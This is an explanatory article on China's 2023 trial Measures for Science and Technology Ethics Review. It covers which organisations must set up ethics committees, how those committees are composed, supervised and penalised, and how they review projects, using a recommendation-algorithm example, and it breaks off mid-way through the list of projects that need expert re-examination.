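# China's 2023 Measures for Ethical Review of Science and Technology: Who Must Have an Ethics Committee and How It Works

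## How ethics committees became compulsory, 2018 to 2023

The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) ("the Measures") are Chinese government rules on the ethical scrutiny of research. They apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organisation must set up a committee to review its projects if it works in a field such as life science, medicine or artificial intelligence (AI) and its research touches ethically sensitive areas. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the full text with a notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), dated 7 September 2023. The ministry published the notice on 8 October, and the Measures took effect on 1 December.

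An ethics review committee is a panel, usually inside the organisation that does the research, that reviews a study's plan before the work begins. Its members include scientists from the field, people with training in ethics or law, and outsiders. They ask whether the likely benefit justifies the risk, whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to, and what the researchers will do if something goes wrong. They can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it, and they review approved studies at intervals. The organisation under review funds the committee and provides its staff and premises, so rules on the committee's independence are important.

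### Medicine first, and a forged approval

For a long time, ethics committees in China were mostly found in hospitals. The main rules before 2023 were the National Health and Family Planning Commission's *涉及人的生物医学研究伦理审查办法* (2016), which covered biomedical research on people and bound only medical and health institutions. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, a commentary on the Measures, Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) observe that China was late to govern research ethics and that its earlier review rules mostly covered human life science and medicine. AI and big data had few ethical norms, despite public anger over AI-assisted fraud, face-swapping and the use of customer data to charge loyal buyers more. Jurisdiction probably explains part of this difference, since a health ministry can write rules for hospitals but software companies answer to other authorities.

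A medical case made ethics approval a national issue. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he had wanted to make them resistant to HIV. An ethics approval surfaced in the name of a private Shenzhen hospital, which denied having given it. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that He had used a forged ethics review document to recruit eight couples. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison.

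The affair showed that an approval did not guarantee that an ethics committee had reviewed the research. A university scientist had used a hospital's certificate to recruit volunteers, who could not easily check whether a committee had ever met. The court convicted He of practising medicine illegally, not of breaking the rules for ethics review. The Measures do not mention the case, but the first violation they list is obtaining an approval by fraud, or forging or altering one.

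### From a national commission to a duty on organisations

The political response began on 24 July 2019, when the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform, a Communist Party body under Xi Jinping that steers institutional change, approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. According to *以科学共同体实践机制推进科技伦理治理* (Pan and Yang, 2023), the Central Commission described research ethics at the same meeting as a set of values that all scientific and technical activity must observe, wording that already reached well beyond hospitals.

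The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, introduced a clause on medical and research work with human genes and embryos, which Wang, in *试论我国生物科技伦理治理现代化的问题和策略*, counts among the milestones in the field. In December 2021 the legislature revised the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, the basic statute on research policy. The revised law makes research institutions, universities and companies responsible for managing ethics in their own work and requires them to establish review mechanisms in line with national rules. It does not specify what form a committee should take or which organisations need one.

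A policy document filled part of that gap. The General Offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, released it in March 2022. An English version is available as CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The Opinions place the main responsibility for ethics on the organisation that does the research, companies included, and ask it to do several things:

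- set up an ethics committee where its work calls for one, and give that committee the means to act independently;
- put any project involving people or laboratory animals before the committee, or commission another organisation's committee if it cannot form its own;
- train its staff, keep watch on high-risk projects and investigate violations itself.

Organisations in life science, medicine and AI must have an ethics committee. In CSET's English translation, so must any organisation whose research involves sensitive areas, because the translation joins the two conditions with "or". Under Article 4 of the Measures, the duty applies to organisations that meet both conditions.

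The Opinions also outlined much of the system that the Measures later established. They called for a list of high-risk activities, registration of those activities, and expert re-examination of the ethics reviews of the riskiest projects. They also named sanctions, including recovery of grant money and temporary bans from state-funded research. Some of the programme moved slowly. The national learned society for research ethics that the Opinions called for was not founded until 27 November 2026, according to *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (Wen and Fan, 2026). The article still lists the gene-edited babies first among the ethical challenges it names.

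The authority of the Opinions is open to some question. The science ministry's July 2021 draft was titled "Guiding Opinions", and CSET's translator treats the removal of "Guiding" as a downgrade. But the bodies that issued the final version rank far above a ministry, and their rank probably mattered more than the title to the ministries that had to act on the document.

### Two texts in one year

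New rules again came first in medicine. On 18 February 2023, the National Health Commission, the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued rules for life science and medical research involving humans (the "medical measures"). The notice, the National Health Commission's *关于印发涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法的通知* (2023), extends the duty to have an ethics committee beyond health institutions to universities and research institutes that do such research. Wei and Xu (2024), in *解读《涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法》发展负责任研究与创新*, interpret this extension as a response to new ethical problems and to the growth of biotechnology and research spending.

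The change directly affected scientists in He's position, because a university with human-subject research now needed its own committee. The medical measures cover companies mainly as partners of hospitals and universities. A hospital or university that works with a company, or supplies it with human samples or data, must review the project and specify by contract how the company may use the material. The measures do not cover research on algorithms that involves no life science or medical question.

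The science ministry published a draft of the general rules on 4 April 2023. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, reproduces it in English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The wording of the duty to have an ethics committee was already almost final, and the later changes to committees and procedure were mostly refinements.

The body giving political approval changed between the medical measures and the final text. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission had passed the medical measures, and the State Council had consented to them. In March 2023 the Party leadership created a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct science policy and placed the ethics commission under it as an expert advisory body. The September notice therefore records the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission.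 Under Article 40 of the Measures, the ministry guides supervision nationwide and consults the ethics commission for professional and academic advice on important matters.

### What committees were like before the Measures

Organisations managed research ethics poorly before the Measures, according to a survey covering 11 provinces, regions and cities that Zhao Xuemei and colleagues published in 2023. Zhou and colleagues cite the survey as finding that managers had a weak sense of responsibility, internal rules were incomplete, and researchers and committee members received too little training. Organisations checked loosely when staff applied for projects, published papers or registered results. They also cared more about the speed of a review than its quality, and more about the first review than about what happened afterwards.

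The same commentary describes where committees were missing. Universities had them mainly in their medical schools. Most small research institutes and institutes doing secret work had none. Only a few pharmaceutical companies had formed one, although such firms employ many people with medical training. Most institutes and companies in AI and other emerging technologies had no committee either. Some organisations knew they should manage research ethics but deliberately avoided it.

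Having an ethics committee did not guarantee a review. Grant programmes set tight deadlines, and Zhou and colleagues, drawing on a 2021 article by Song Yingdeng about state-funded projects, report that many committees did not and could not examine applications in substance. They stamped the form so that the application could be submitted. Some of those projects then won funding and went ahead without any real review. Zhou and colleagues do not estimate how many approvals were of this kind.

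*创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) gives figures on coverage from shortly after the Measures took effect, based on questionnaires that 313 organisations completed between May and July 2024.

| Type of organisation | Number in the survey | Share with an ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 100% |
| Universities | 99 | 86.9% |
| Research institutes | 72 | 77.8% |
| Companies | 89 | 19.1% |

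The sample leans towards organisations likely to have a committee, because the researchers approached only those that had held national key research projects in biomedicine and population health since 2016. Committees were probably less common among Chinese companies in general. The survey took place at least five months after the duty began, so the shares of organisations with a committee are unlikely to have been higher before the duty took effect.

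Officials did not dispute the general picture. *中国科技伦理治理的问题挑战及对策建议* (2024), by Song, Huo and Deng of the science ministry's own evaluation centre, lists incomplete rules, weak supervision, non-standard reviews and a shortage of specialists. They submitted the revised article three days before the date on the Measures. According to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023), the issuing bodies wanted to tackle similar problems: unclear responsibilities, non-standard procedures and imperfect review mechanisms.

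### Who issued the Measures, and what legal force they have

The ten bodies that issued the Measures cover most places where research happens in China. Five belong to the State Council: the science ministry, which led the work; the National Health Commission; and the ministries of education, of agriculture and rural affairs, and of industry and information technology. Three are national academies: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The other two are the China Association for Science and Technology, an umbrella body for learned societies, and the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates recommendation algorithms and generative AI services, did not sign.

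The Measures rank low in China's legal hierarchy. Laws passed by the legislature rank highest, followed by the State Council's administrative regulations, departmental rules that ministries promulgate by formal order, and normative documents that ministries circulate by notice. The health commission issued the 2016 rules for hospitals as Order No. 11, under its minister's name. The Measures and the medical measures of February 2023 were both issued as notices. The 2016 rules therefore formally outrank both, although they are older and narrower, and the medical measures contain no clause repealing them. Zhou and colleagues complain that hospitals now face a growing number of rules whose order of precedence is hard to determine.

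The Measures' rank as a normative document matters most when someone breaks the rules, because under China's Administrative Penalty Law such a document cannot create penalties. Articles 47 and 48 therefore list violations by organisations, researchers and committee members, and leave punishment to whichever authority has jurisdiction under existing laws and regulations. The most obvious of these is the revised Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which allows authorities to halt research that violates ethics, reclaim public funds and bar those responsible from state-funded projects for a time. Rank also matters in court, where a person who sues over an official decision can ask the judges to examine the normative document behind it. The judges can decline to rely on a provision they find unlawful.

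Organisations cannot treat the Measures as mere advice, because the bodies that issued them supervise or fund much of the research in question. A top Party commission's consent also gives the text political weight that its legal form does not show. The Opinions had set the higher goal of turning important ethics norms into laws and regulations, with the legislative groundwork concentrated between 2021 and 2025. In 2023, however, the detailed duty to have a committee still rested on a notice.

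The title of the Measures includes the word "trial" (试行), which Chinese authorities attach to rules they expect to revise after some experience. Such rules are binding from the day they take effect, and the Measures set no end date for the trial. Article 53 lets provincial authorities and national ministries write their own detailed rules for their region or industry, as ten bodies led by the industry ministry did for AI in 2026.

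## Who must have a committee, who sits on it and who supervises it

Article 2 of the Measures determines which projects need ethics review, and Article 4 determines which organisations must have their own ethics committee. A project can need review even if its organisation is not required to have a committee, in which case the organisation must take the project to another organisation's committee.

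### Projects that need review

Article 2 of the Measures covers four kinds of research and development:

- work with people as participants, including tests, surveys and observation, and work that uses human biological samples or personal data;
- work with laboratory animals;
- work that involves neither directly but may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development;
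- work for which another law, regulation or state rule requires ethics review.

These categories are broad. The first covers both a questionnaire for schoolchildren and a model that a company trains on customer records. The article makes no exception for small projects or for research that a company funds itself.

The last category includes duties that other regulators impose. Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a law firm's guide to the Measures, gives several examples. Providers of recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis" services (which generate or alter text, images, sound or video) must have systems for ethics review. Anyone who collects, stores or uses Chinese human genetic resources, or supplies them abroad, must first obtain approval from a qualified ethics committee.

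### Organisations that need their own committee

Article 4 makes every university, research institute, medical institution and company responsible for managing the ethics review of its own work. The duty to set up a committee is narrower and depends on both the organisation's field and whether its research involves "sensitive areas" (科技伦理敏感领域). Other organisations with projects to review may set up a committee if their circumstances call for one.

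The table applies the two articles to some typical cases.

| Organisation and project | Does the project need review? | Must the organisation have a committee? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug developer testing a new compound on animals and then on patients | Yes | Almost certainly |
| AI company training a recommendation model on user data | Yes, because it uses personal data | Only if the research touches a sensitive area |
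| Education institute surveying pupils | Yes, because people take part | Probably not, but it may set one up |
| Materials laboratory whose work involves no people, animals or wider ethical risk | No | No |

The second row is hard to settle because the Measures do not define sensitive areas. Han Kun's *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023), a commentary by another Chinese law firm, concludes that a company must have a committee if its business involves sensitive areas and it has a substantial need for ethics review. Han Kun added the "substantial need" test itself, since Article 4 sets no threshold for the volume of work. The firm gives developers of new drugs and medical devices as examples. It advises other companies to decide according to their business and research, and to consider using an outside committee. It also warns that life science, medicine and AI are vast and expanding fields, and regrets that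 regulators have not drawn a clearer line.

Other lawyers read the duty differently. Zhong Lun states that companies in fields such as life science, medicine and AI must have a committee, and leaves out the condition about sensitive areas. Toby Mak, a patent attorney who worked from a machine translation, takes the duty to cover specifically the activities in the appendix, the re-examination list. The wording of the Measures does not support this reading well, though it would give companies a definite answer. Article 4 does not mention the list, while Article 5 expressly does when it gives committees the task of identifying listed projects. The list also has a different purpose, to pick out projects risky enough for a second review. Work on the list is very likely sensitive, but other work may be too.

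The lack of a definition of "sensitive" research affects who reviews a project more than whether it needs review. A company that considers its research not sensitive can do without a committee, but it still violates Article 47 if it starts an Article 2 project without approval. Without a committee, it avoids duties such as registering the committee and reporting on its work each year, so regulators may never learn of the company's judgement. Enforcement would also be awkward because Article 47 does not list the lack of a committee as a violation. An authority would have to use the catch-all clause for other breaches and argue, without a definition, that the research was sensitive.

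For some AI companies, commercial needs may matter more than whether the law requires a committee. Zhong Lun reports that a working ethics committee has become an important criterion when AI companies apply to register their algorithms. According to Xinmin Evening News' *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), the drafters of the later AI rules also tried a different test, asking organisations with the means (有条件的单位) in their draft to set up an AI ethics committee.

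### Review by another organisation's committee

Article 13 requires a written commission to another ethics committee in three situations:

- the organisation has a committee, but the committee is not up to the review;
- the organisation has no committee;
- the researcher has no employer.

CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), leaves out the last of these. The Chinese phrase 无单位人员 means people without a work unit, the usual term for an employer or host institution. CSET translates it as a condition that the organisation "has no personnel to carry out S&T activities" and combines this with the condition that it has no committee. An English reader could therefore conclude that an organisation with researchers but no committee has no duty to commission a review, although such organisations are the ordinary case in the Chinese text.

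The provision for independent researchers is new. The April 2023 draft, which AGORA reproduces, covered only organisations. Zhou and colleagues point out that people without an employer previously had to affiliate with an institution to do research. They add that nobody has yet worked out how an outside committee should control the quality of such a person's research or carry out follow-up reviews. A university can call in its own staff and inspect their laboratories, but a committee with only a written commission may have little power to do either.

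Article 13 requires the outside committee to "meet the requirements" but does not list them. It sets no rules on fees and does not divide responsibility between the committee and the organisation that commissions it. It also does not release an organisation from Article 4, so a company that must have its own committee remains in breach if it sends all its projects to an outside one instead.

Zhou and colleagues doubt that small research institutes and companies can run a competent committee alone. They suggest that provincial authorities find out which institutes need help and form regional committees for them. Article 4 similarly calls for experiments with specialist and regional review centres, and the AI Measures of 2026 provide for service centres.

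### Members and duties

An ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and several deputy chairs. Article 7 requires scientific or technical peers with a relevant background and experts in fields such as ethics and law. The committee must include people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. Members serve terms of up to five years, with no limit on the number of terms.

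These minimums are low. A committee of six employees and one outsider would be enough, provided it had the required mix of expertise and gender. The outsider can be another scientist, because Article 7 does not require a lay member or anyone who represents research participants.

The ministry changed two details of membership after the draft. The final text drops sociology, which the draft named alongside ethics and law, so a committee may include a sociologist but does not have to. Under the draft, organisations in ethnic minority areas were to consider including members of minority groups. The final version requires committees in ethnic autonomous areas to have members who know local conditions. This is a firmer duty, but an organisation can meet it without appointing anyone from a minority.

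Under Article 8, members must be competent to review research and have a good record of research integrity. They must attend meetings on time, give independent and impartial opinions, keep what they learn confidential, withdraw when they have a conflict of interest and take regular training. The final text added the Constitution to the rules they must obey and state secrets to the information they must protect. Both additions suit a system that also covers institutes doing secret research.

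Article 5 gives the committee seven duties:

1. write its own management rules and working standards;
2. advise on ethics and guide researchers in assessing the risks of their projects;
3. review projects and monitor them throughout;
4. decide whether a proposed project is on the re-examination list;
5. train its members in review and the organisation's researchers in ethics;
6. receive complaints about ethics and help investigate them;
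7. register, report and cooperate with the competent authority.

A committee therefore does much more than vote on applications, and some of its tasks can conflict. It may advise a team on a project, approve the project and later receive a complaint about it. The fourth duty is especially important because a listed project goes to outside experts only if someone recognises that it is on the list. Zhou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on researchers and their organisations to report such projects themselves. They argue that some will avoid scrutiny on purpose and others will report late or not at all because they are badly managed.

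### Independence from the employer

The organisation must provide its committee with staff, premises and funding, and take "effective measures" to ensure that it reviews projects independently. The draft specified full-time or part-time staff. The final wording leaves staffing arrangements to the organisation, which is convenient for a small company but makes it harder to show that a committee has too few staff.

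One objection to this design is that the organisation that wants a project approved also sets up and pays for the committee. The Measures contain no rule on who appoints the members, so in practice the organisation chooses them and decides whether to renew their terms. Most members may be colleagues of the applicants, and some may be junior to them. If the committee refuses a project, the organisation can lose a grant or a product.

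Several provisions partly address this objection. Outside members and conflict-of-interest rules make it harder for a research team to approve its own work. Article 6 requires a charter and records that let others trace how the committee reached a decision. Under Article 48, members can be punished for favouritism, abuse of power and neglect of duty. For listed projects, experts convened by the competent authority check the committee's opinion.

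The most direct protection is Article 47, which makes it a violation to interfere with or obstruct ethics review. A manager who orders a committee to approve a project now breaks a specific rule. The April draft contained no such clause.

That clause works best against open pressure, which leaves evidence. It does little about members who approve weak projects because they expect trouble if they refuse. The Measures do not protect members from dismissal, guarantee the committee a separate budget or reserve a fixed share of seats for outsiders. An organisation can build an independent committee under these rules, but it can also satisfy most of them on paper with a committee that defers to management. Commissioning an outside committee does not fully solve the problem either, since that committee may hope for more work from the same client.

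### Hospitals and other sectors with their own rules

Many hospitals already had ethics committees before the Measures, and Article 54 covers how the old rules relate to the new ones. A national ministry's special rules for committees or reviews in its field take priority as long as they conform to the "spirit" of the Measures. The draft required the sector's rules to be at least as strict as the Measures.

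The change gives ministries more freedom to adapt the system to their industries, and Han Kun notes that companies may indirectly gain some flexibility too. But it is harder to judge whether a ministry's rules follow the spirit of the Measures than whether they meet a minimum. A ministry that allowed five-member committees would have fallen short of the seven members required under the draft, but under the final text it could argue that smaller committees serve the same purpose.

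For medicine, Han Kun expects the Measures and the medical measures to apply together, with the health authorities' rules taking priority where they are more specific. The firm had asked in its commentary on the draft, *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》* (2023), whether hospitals and universities would need two committees. Zhou and colleagues conclude from Article 54 that a hospital whose committee works well generally does not need a second one. But the hospital must make sure that the existing committee can handle the wider ethical questions in the Measures as well as medical ones. This reading is sensible because two committees reviewing the same trial would add work and could disagree.

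### Supervision and registration

The final text gives the science ministry the role of guiding supervision nationwide, which the draft did not, but leaves day-to-day supervision to the competent authorities. Article 52 defines these as the national ministries in charge of each industry and the provincial departments that each provincial government designates for a field. Their responsibilities depend on their legal powers and on affiliation (隶属关系), meaning which body an organisation belongs to. Affiliation is clear for a university under the education ministry, but private companies usually have no superior body.

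A hospital may therefore answer to health, drug and science departments, and Zhou and colleagues warn of inconsistent standards and repeated inspections. They propose that the national or provincial ethics commissions coordinate the work. Han Kun found the draft's division of supervision unclear. At the time, the government was also moving the centre that handles human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health commission. The final text kept the draft's basic division of supervision.

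Supervisors get much of their information from the registration platform, to which organisations owe three kinds of filing.

| What the organisation files | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Its ethics committee | 30 days after setting it up | Members, charter and working rules |
| Each project on the re-examination list | 30 days after ethics approval | Project plan and results of the review and re-examination |
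| Annual reports | 31 March | The committee's work in the previous year and the progress of listed projects |

The 30 days are calendar days, and organisations must update the first two filings when the facts change. The Measures do not require an authority to approve a committee before it starts work, or organisations to register ordinary projects individually. To find out how well a committee handled a routine study, an authority would have to ask for the file or wait for a complaint.

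Hospitals face an additional burden because the health commission already runs a registration system for medical research, and some provinces and cities have their own. Zhou and colleagues ask the authorities to connect these systems, since it is unclear whether a hospital and an outside partner must both register a joint project. They fear that duplicate filing will waste researchers' time and increase the risk of data leaks.

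Certification could eventually give supervisors more information about the quality of ethics committees. A passage added to Article 41 after the draft commits the state to promoting a certification system for the committees and encourages organisations to take part. Han Kun expects certification to help identify qualified committees, which would also help organisations that need to commission one under Article 13. But participation is voluntary, and Article 41 does not set a standard or a date.

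### Complaints and investigations

Anyone may report a suspected violation to the organisation doing the research or to the competent authority. The organisation has the first responsibility to investigate its own staff. It holds the records and can stop the work at once, but it could also play down a case that would embarrass it.

Article 49 assigns some investigations to bodies outside the organisation. If the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the authority above it investigates. If it has no such authority, as with most private companies, the provincial science department takes charge. Competent authorities organise the investigation of major cases. If a case involves a state-funded project, the body that manages the grant investigates under its own rules.

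The science ministry has since strengthened the duty to investigate. Its *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026), in force since 20 March 2026, sets out how authorities handle research misconduct in general. An organisation violates these rules if it investigates late or inadequately, or if it conceals or tolerates violations by its staff. An organisation that conceals violations is normally banned from state-funded research, for up to two years in milder cases and permanently in the worst.

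The 2026 rules also set out a procedure authorities may follow in ethics cases. A report must identify the accused and offer evidence or leads that investigators can check. Authorities have 15 working days to decide whether to accept it. They should finish the case within six months, but can extend this by up to six more if the case is exceptionally complex. The accused can respond before the decision and challenge it afterwards, including in court.

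### The route to penalties

The Measures set no fines of their own, so an authority must find a penalty in a law or regulation. In most ethics cases it starts with the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, available in English as China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021). Article 107 prohibits research that violates scientific ethics, and Article 112 sets out the consequences.

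Those consequences depend on the facts of the case. The violator must first correct the problem. In the Chinese text, which Han Kun quotes, either the researcher's employer or the competent authority can order this, while the English version mentions only the authority. The authority halts the research, reclaims public funds and confiscates illegal gains only if the project received such funds or produced such gains. The temporary ban from state-funded research applies only in serious cases, when the authority also publicises the violation and temporarily bars the violator from applying for related permits. The managers and staff directly responsible also face penalties.

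Article 112 does not set an amount for fines over ethics violations. It refers to administrative penalties "according to law", so a fine needs a basis in another provision. Its second paragraph does provide for fines against people who fabricate results or trade in academic papers. A project that misuses personal data may still bring a fine under data protection law, and a crime leads to prosecution.

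Article 112 less clearly covers a purely procedural breach. A company that runs a harmless user study without review has violated the Measures, but an authority might struggle to show that the study itself violated scientific ethics. Article 113 of the Law, which deals with breaches of the rules for managing research, may fit better. It provides for correction orders, warnings and public reprimands, but its heavier measures concern public funding. These are a serious threat to a university that depends on grants, but much less so to a software company that pays for its own research and needs no research permit.

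## How a committee reviews a project

The Measures set out four procedures. Most projects go through a general procedure, which centres on a committee meeting. Low-risk work and small changes can follow a simplified procedure. Activities on the re-examination list also need expert re-examination, and an emergency procedure shortens the timetable. As a hypothetical example, a company runs a short-video app and has an ethics committee of 15 members. It plans a recommendation system that will learn from users' viewing histories and choose which news clips and commentary millions of people see, so the system could sway public opinion.

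### Risk assessment and application

Researchers first assess a project's risks themselves. Under Article 9, the committee writes the organisation's assessment method and guides researchers in using it. If the assessment shows that a project falls within Article 2, the project leader must apply for review. The recommendation system needs review because it uses personal data.

Zhou and colleagues doubt that organisations are ready for this step, because risk is hard to quantify and there are few methods for assessing it. The only reference they offer is the drug regulator's June 2023 guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of new medicines. That guidance probably wouldn't help much with a system whose main danger is its influence on what people believe. They suggest that each organisation create a risk assessment unit to develop methods with its ethics committee.

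The project leader then submits an application, which must include:

- an overview of the project, with its purpose, its necessity and any earlier ethics reviews;
- the project plan, the likely ethical risks, the measures to control them, an emergency plan and the form in which the results will appear;
- proof that the organisations involved are legally qualified, and details of the team's experience, ethics training, funding and conflicts of interest;
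- consent forms and documents on the source of any data, biological samples or animals;
- a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The committee can ask for other documents. Local authorities can supply templates, as the Chongqing science bureau did in its operating guidelines for ethics review, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024). The bureau's application form covers the purpose, scientific basis, procedure, risks and value of the research. A committee secretary then signs an acceptance notice with a case number.

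Under Article 10, the committee decides whether to accept the application and tells the applicant which procedure applies. If documents are missing, it must name all of them at once, so it cannot delay a project with repeated requests. The committee has 30 days to decide on a project after accepting the application, but Article 10 sets no deadline for acceptance.

Joint projects can need more than one review. If the company develops its system with a foreign university, the project must pass the ethics reviews required by each partner's country before it starts. For any project with several partners, the lead organisation may arrange for them to cooperate on reviews and recognise one another's results. The draft that AGORA reproduces made such cooperation compulsory. The medical measures require the lead institution and every participating institution to organise a review, but a participating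 institution's committee can use a simplified procedure to confirm the lead institution's opinion.

### The meeting and the criteria

The chair, or a deputy the chair names, runs the meeting. Under Article 14, at least five members must attend, and they must include the "different categories" of member in Article 7. It is unclear whether these categories are only the fields of expertise or also include people from outside the organisation. If they are only fields of expertise, five of the organisation's own employees could hold a valid meeting.

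The committee can ask the project leader to attend and explain the plan. It can also invite outside advisers who have no direct interest in the project, but they cannot vote. Video meetings are allowed if they follow the committee's own rules. Chongqing's guidelines also require members and advisers to declare in writing, for each project, whether they have a conflict of interest.

Under the review criteria in Article 15, every project needs scientific and social value, a reasonable balance of risk and benefit, qualified staff, suitable facilities, and workable plans for controlling risks and handling emergencies. Researchers must also manage their conflicts of interest.

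Other criteria depend on the type of research. If people take part, the committee checks that recruitment is fair, that the consent form is complete and easy to understand, and that participants will receive proper treatment or compensation for injury. It also checks how researchers will handle samples and personal data and protect vulnerable groups. If the research uses animals, researchers must replace, reduce and refine their use, obtain them lawfully and meet welfare standards.

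The test for data and algorithms has five parts:

- The organisation handles data, from collection and storage to processing and use, in line with state rules on data security and personal information. The same applies to its development of new data technology.
- It has a suitable plan for monitoring data security risks and responding to emergencies.
- It designs, builds and applies algorithms, models and systems according to principles such as fairness, impartiality, transparency, reliability and controllability, and meets relevant state requirements.
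- Its plans for assessing and reviewing ethical risks and for handling emergencies are reasonable.
- Its measures to protect users' rights and interests are comprehensive and appropriate.

This test is much fuller than the one in the draft, which applied the principles only to the development of algorithms and did not mention users' rights. CSET's translation of the final text leaves out the rule that algorithms must meet relevant state requirements. For a recommendation system, those requirements include some of the most concrete standards. A later overview by Han Kun, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), lists several that a committee can check directly: users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and the provider must explain the basic logic behind them and offer a mode for minors that limits content and viewing time.

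The general principles are harder to apply. A fair news feed might give publishers equal exposure, or it might serve every group of users equally well, and the Measures do not specify which aim applies or how to measure it. Zhai Xiaomei, a member of the national ethics commission, says the Measures will help overcome the lack of unified criteria (Jiang, 2023, *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*). Committees now have a common set of questions, but two committees could still judge the same feed differently.

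Consent is also a problem if the company wants to compare two versions of the feed, because users who know about the experiment may change their behaviour. In psychological research, the medical measures let researchers explain the study and ask for consent afterwards if participants come to no harm and the committee agrees. Researchers must then exclude the data of anyone who refuses. The Measures contain no such rule for tests on app users.

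### The decision and the vote

The committee can approve the project, approve it after changes, require a second review after changes, or refuse it. It must specify any changes it wants and give reasons for a refusal. In the example, it might approve the system on condition that users can easily turn off recommendations based on their political interests. If the company had not tested how the system spreads false news, the committee could require those tests and a second review.

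Under Article 16, a decision needs the support of at least two-thirds of the members present. If five of the company's 15 members attend, four votes are enough to approve the system. The medical measures require the support of more than half of all members, present or absent, so this committee would need eight votes, and a meeting of five could not approve the system.

The table compares the two rules at different levels of attendance.

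| Size of committee | Members present | Votes needed under the Measures | Votes needed under the medical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 15 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 8 |

According to Zhou and colleagues, the ministries changed the rule to suit organisations outside medicine, and the change should help smaller institutions and those with new committees hold reviews without difficulty. This explanation is only partly convincing, because in a committee of seven, the smallest allowed, the Measures never require fewer votes than the medical rule. They require fewer only in larger committees, and only when many members are absent.

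The drawback is that a small part of a large committee can decide for the whole committee. In the example, ten members have no say in the decision on a system that will reach millions of people, and whoever picks the meeting date can influence the result. Unlike the medical rules, the Measures also do not require committees to record dissenting opinions in detail. An organisation can correct both weaknesses by requiring a higher quorum and a record of dissent in its charter.

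The two-thirds rule covers every decision, so a refusal also needs four votes out of five. If three members vote to approve the system and two vote to refuse it, the committee has reached no decision, and Article 16 provides no way to break the deadlock. Votes can also split three ways on Chongqing's sample ballot, which offers approval, approval after necessary changes, and refusal. The ballot omits a second review after changes, although the guidelines allow one.

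### Deadlines, appeals and follow-up

The committee should normally decide within 30 days of accepting the application. It can take longer in special circumstances, but it must state how much longer. The ministry added this requirement after the draft.

An applicant who disagrees can appeal in writing, with reasons and evidence, but only to the committee that made the decision. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee must decide again. The draft made this second decision final, but the published text dropped that provision. It also created no higher body to hear appeals, so in theory the applicant could appeal to the same committee again. Article 18 sets no deadline for the appeal or the answer, whereas the AI Measures of 2026 set short deadlines for both.

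A company might also take a refused project to an outside committee. Article 13 does not provide for this when the first committee is competent, and the company would have to mention the earlier review on the application form. The outside committee could then ask why the first one refused.

After approving an ordinary project, the committee must carry out follow-up reviews, generally at least every 12 months (Article 19). It checks whether the team has kept to the plan and its risk controls, and whether new risks have appeared. It can suspend or end the project.

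If a change in the plan or in outside conditions may alter the ethical risks, Article 20 requires the project leader to report it promptly rather than wait for the next follow-up review. The committee can then let the work continue, suspend it or review it again. The rule is easier to apply to a drug trial with a fixed plan than to a recommendation system that learns from new data every day. A company running such a system would be wise to agree with its committee in advance which changes to report, such as a new source of news or a new target for the algorithm.

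### Simplified review

Article 22 allows a simplified review on any of three grounds:

- the likelihood and severity of the ethical risks do not exceed minimal risk;
- the change to an approved plan is small and does not affect the balance of risk and benefit;
- the review is a follow-up of a project that has had no major adjustment.

Minimal risk means the ordinary risk of daily life or of a health check-up. This definition suits a blood test better than an algorithm. People use recommendation systems every day, so a company could argue that a new one poses only an everyday risk. That argument would be weak for a system that can sway public opinion, but more plausible for one that recommends recipes.

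The chair assigns at least two members to the review, and their decision must explain why the simplified procedure applies. The committee can also adjust the frequency of follow-up reviews for a project that goes through this procedure. The project must go to a full meeting if:

1. the result is negative;
2. there are doubts about the content under review;
3. the reviewers disagree;
4. a reviewer asks for a meeting.

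Two reviewers can therefore approve a project but cannot refuse one. This protects applicants from a hasty refusal, but the main protection against a hasty approval is the chair's choice of reviewers. Unlike the medical measures, the Measures do not require reviewers to report their opinion to a committee meeting, where colleagues could question it.

The medical measures exempt some research from review, including certain studies of public or anonymised data. The exemption does not apply if the research harms people or involves sensitive personal information or commercial interests. The Measures, by contrast, contain no general exemption for low-risk projects within Article 2, so even the safest of these projects need at least a simplified review.

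### Expert re-examination

The company's system probably needs a second review, because the re-examination list includes algorithms that can influence public opinion. The list of 2023 has seven items:

1. research to create new species that would have a major effect on human life and health, values or the environment;
2. research that introduces human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and then grows them into individuals in an animal's womb;
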